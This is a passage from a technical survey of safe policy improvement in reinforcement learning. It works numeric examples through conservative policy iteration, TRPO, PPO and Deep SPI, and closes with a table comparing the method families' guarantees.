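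The experimental design favours the shield, because entering an unsafe state reduces reward in all four problems. In other problems, a shield could forbid a high-reward action that carries a small risk. The improvement guarantee is relative to the shielded baseline, which may have a lower return than the original, so anyone who cares about return has to compare the two baselines separately.

The safety guarantee is also weakest where the measured benefit is greatest. On Frozen Lake, with three possible outcomes per action and the paper's confidence level of 90%, three records of a state-action pair give a margin of error above 1, which is too wide to constrain a probability. A margin of 0.1 requires about 480 records. With fewer, a state may have no action that meets the safety requirement. The method then permits the actions closest to meeting it, and the theorem no longer applies.

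### What a small step guarantees

An owner who can run each new policy for a while does not have to rely on old records alone, but still needs to know how much they can safely change the policy before measuring again.

The advantage of action a in state s is q_π(s, a) − v_π(s), the gain from taking it once instead of following π. For a new policy π′, let u(s) be the average advantage of the actions it takes in s. The identity behind DRADP's lower bound holds for any function v:

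ρ(π′) = α·v + d_π′·(L_π′v − v)/(1 − γ).

Choose v = v_π. Then α·v is ρ(π), and L_π′v_π − v_π is u, so

ρ(π′) − ρ(π) = d_π′·u/(1 − γ).

Kakade and Langford (2002) prove this performance-difference identity in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* by adding and subtracting v_π at every step of the new policy's path.

The formula uses the occupancy of the new policy, which the owner has not yet run. If the old policy is (b, c) and the new one is (b, d), the advantage of d in s2 is 1 + 0.9 × 90 − 90 = −8. The new policy spends 0.9 of its time in s2, so the return changes by −0.9 × 8/0.1 = −72. Using the old policy's share of 0.09 instead, the owner would predict a change of only −7.2.

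Kakade and Langford control this mismatch by mixing the policies. At each step, let the mixed policy π_h follow π′ with probability h and π otherwise. Its average advantage over π in state s is h·u(s), because π has no advantage over itself. The probability that it has not yet used π′ before step t is (1 − h)^t, and in that case the process is distributed as under π. Otherwise the state could be anywhere, but the average advantage there is at least −ε, where ε is the largest absolute value of u. Adding up over all steps gives

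ρ(π_h) − ρ(π) ≥ (h/(1 − γ))·[ d_π·u − 2hγε/(1 − γ(1 − h)) ].

The first term in the brackets uses only the old policy's occupancy, which the owner can measure. The second term is a penalty that shrinks to zero as h does, so a positive average advantage guarantees an improvement for a small enough step.

For the change from (b, c) to (a, c), the advantage is 8 in s0 and 0 elsewhere, so d_π·u is 0.8. The bound is positive only for h below 0.0058. It is highest at about h = 0.0029, where it guarantees a gain of 0.011, although switching completely would gain 8.

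Conservative policy iteration repeats such steps. In each round it looks for a policy with a high average advantage, estimates that advantage from new runs, sets h accordingly, and stops when the advantage is small. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update improves the policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, values are multiplied by 1 − γ, and the search comes within ξ of the highest average advantage. The method then stops after at most 72R²/ξ² rounds, which is 720,000 for R = 10 and ξ = 0.1.

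The improvement is measured on average over the distribution of states from which the runs start. Kakade and Langford recommend starting from a wide range of states, so that the method also learns in states the current policy seldom visits. But a policy can improve on average over those states and still get worse from the owner's actual starting distribution, α. Starting every run from α avoids this, though the method may then stop at a poor policy.

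Safe policy iteration (Pirotta et al., 2013) chooses each new policy to maximise a lower bound on its improvement over the old one, and stops when it can no longer guarantee an improvement.

### Trust regions

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, extends the bound from mixtures to any new policy. Let h now be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, that is, half the sum of the absolute differences. Let ε be the largest absolute advantage of any action. Then

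ρ(π′) − ρ(π) ≥ d_π·u/(1 − γ) − 4γεh²/(1 − γ)².

Maximising the right-hand side would guarantee improvement, but the steps would be too small to be practical. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies over the states visited. Within that limit, it maximises the estimated advantage under the old occupancy.

In the change from (b, c) towards (a, c), the bound is positive only if the new probability of a is below 0.0028. A limit of 0.01 on the average divergence allows this probability to rise to 0.095. The return then increases by 0.76, but the bound only rules out a loss of more than 25. TRPO therefore does not guarantee that each step is an improvement. Its limit has no fixed connection to the penalty, the average divergence can be small even when the policy changes greatly in one state, and the advantages are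 estimates.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, is simpler still. It computes the ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s) for each recorded action, and its objective gives no benefit for moving the ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio can still leave that range, because an update made for one state also changes a neural network's behaviour in others.

### Step limits and errors in a learned model

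Limiting the policy change can also limit the damage done by a wrong model. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) study agents that learn a world model, a simulator of their environment, while they improve their policy. An encoder first compresses each observation into an internal state. The model is accurate only in situations the current policy reaches, so a large policy change may take the agent where the model's predictions are wrong. The encoder can also merge two situations that look equivalent under the current policy but call for different actions under a better one.

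Let D be the largest ratio between the new and the old probability of any action. If D is below 1/γ and the encoder stays fixed during the update, then

ρ(π′) − ρ(π) ≥ (improvement in the model) − ζ,

ζ = T·(ℓ_R/γ + K·ℓ_P)·(1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)).

T is the average length of an episode under the old policy. ℓ_R and ℓ_P are the model's average reward and transition errors on the old policy's data, and K measures how quickly values change between neighbouring internal states. D is limited because each step can multiply the weight of an error by D, while discounting multiplies it by γ, so the sum over all steps stays finite only if γD is below 1.

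The result is attractive because the owner can estimate the errors from the current policy's data, which need not cover every state. But the condition is so strict that, with γ = 0.99, no action's probability may rise by more than about 1% of its current value. With D = 1.005, episodes of 100 steps, perfect transition predictions and an average reward error of 0.001, ζ is already 30, while the largest possible return is 100 if rewards are at most 1.

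The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, subtracts the model errors from each action's advantage in PPO, so that PPO's clipping also applies to changes to the encoder. In a small maze, PPO merged two cells that require different actions and reached a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them separate and reached about 8.

Delgrange and colleagues also ran DeepSPI on the standard suite of 57 Atari games, with random delays and repeated actions, and with eight runs per game. It scored higher overall than PPO and a PPO variant with the same model errors added as a separate training goal. A plot comparing DeepSPI with PPO game by game is labeled "41/61", apparently the number of games in which DeepSPI did better, although Delgrange and colleagues report using 57 games. A DeepSPI run took about 62 minutes, compared with 17 for PPO. DeepSPI predicted transitions, but not rewards, better than the PPO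 variant did. A version of DeepSPI that learned its policy entirely inside the model, which is closest to the theorem, had a lower median score than the other methods.

The reported results include scores and prediction errors, but not how often an update made the policy worse. Delgrange and colleagues enforced the limit of 1/γ in the maze, but for Atari they describe using the default settings of a standard PPO implementation. Such defaults commonly allow ratios to change by 10% or more, so the theorem probably does not cover the Atari runs.

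### How the method families compare

Few experiments compare methods from different families. In Nadjahi and colleagues' benchmark, SPIBB was more reliable than penalised rewards. Feng and colleagues found that their intervals were much narrower than intervals with a finite-sample guarantee computed from reweighted trajectories. No experiment described here compares DRADP with SPIBB, robust models or reweighting. Trust-region methods collect new data as they learn, so their scores are not comparable with offline results.

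| Family | What the owner must know | Guarantee | Where caution enters | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRADP | Exact rewards and transitions | Lower bound for every policy | Features that do not separate states | Linear program per policy; search is NP-hard |
| Value-function bounds from records | A class containing the true value function | Lower bound for a fixed policy, with stated probability | Size of the class, sampling allowance | Manageable for suitable classes; search over policies is hard |
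| Pessimistic offline learning | Suitable function classes, enough coverage | Near-optimality or no decline, in theory | Worst values that fit the data | Often intractable; neural versions lose the guarantee |
| Robust models | A list of states, error limits | Lower bound for every policy, with stated probability | Every transition errs in the worst direction | Polynomial for rectangular sets |
| Reweighted trajectories | Logged action probabilities, independent runs | Lower bound for one tested policy, with stated probability | Large weights on long runs | Cheap test |
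| SPIBB | A list of states, the baseline or an estimate of it | No decline beyond a tolerance, usually a very large one | Rare actions keep their old probability | Polynomial |
| Conservative policy iteration | Ability to run each new policy | Every step improves, with stated probability | Very small steps | Cheap steps, but very many |
| Trust regions | Ability to run each new policy | None for the practical versions | Limit on each step | Moderate; suits neural networks |
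| Deep SPI | Same, plus small model errors | Gain in the model minus an error term | Ratio limit of 1/γ | Nearly four times PPO's time on Atari |
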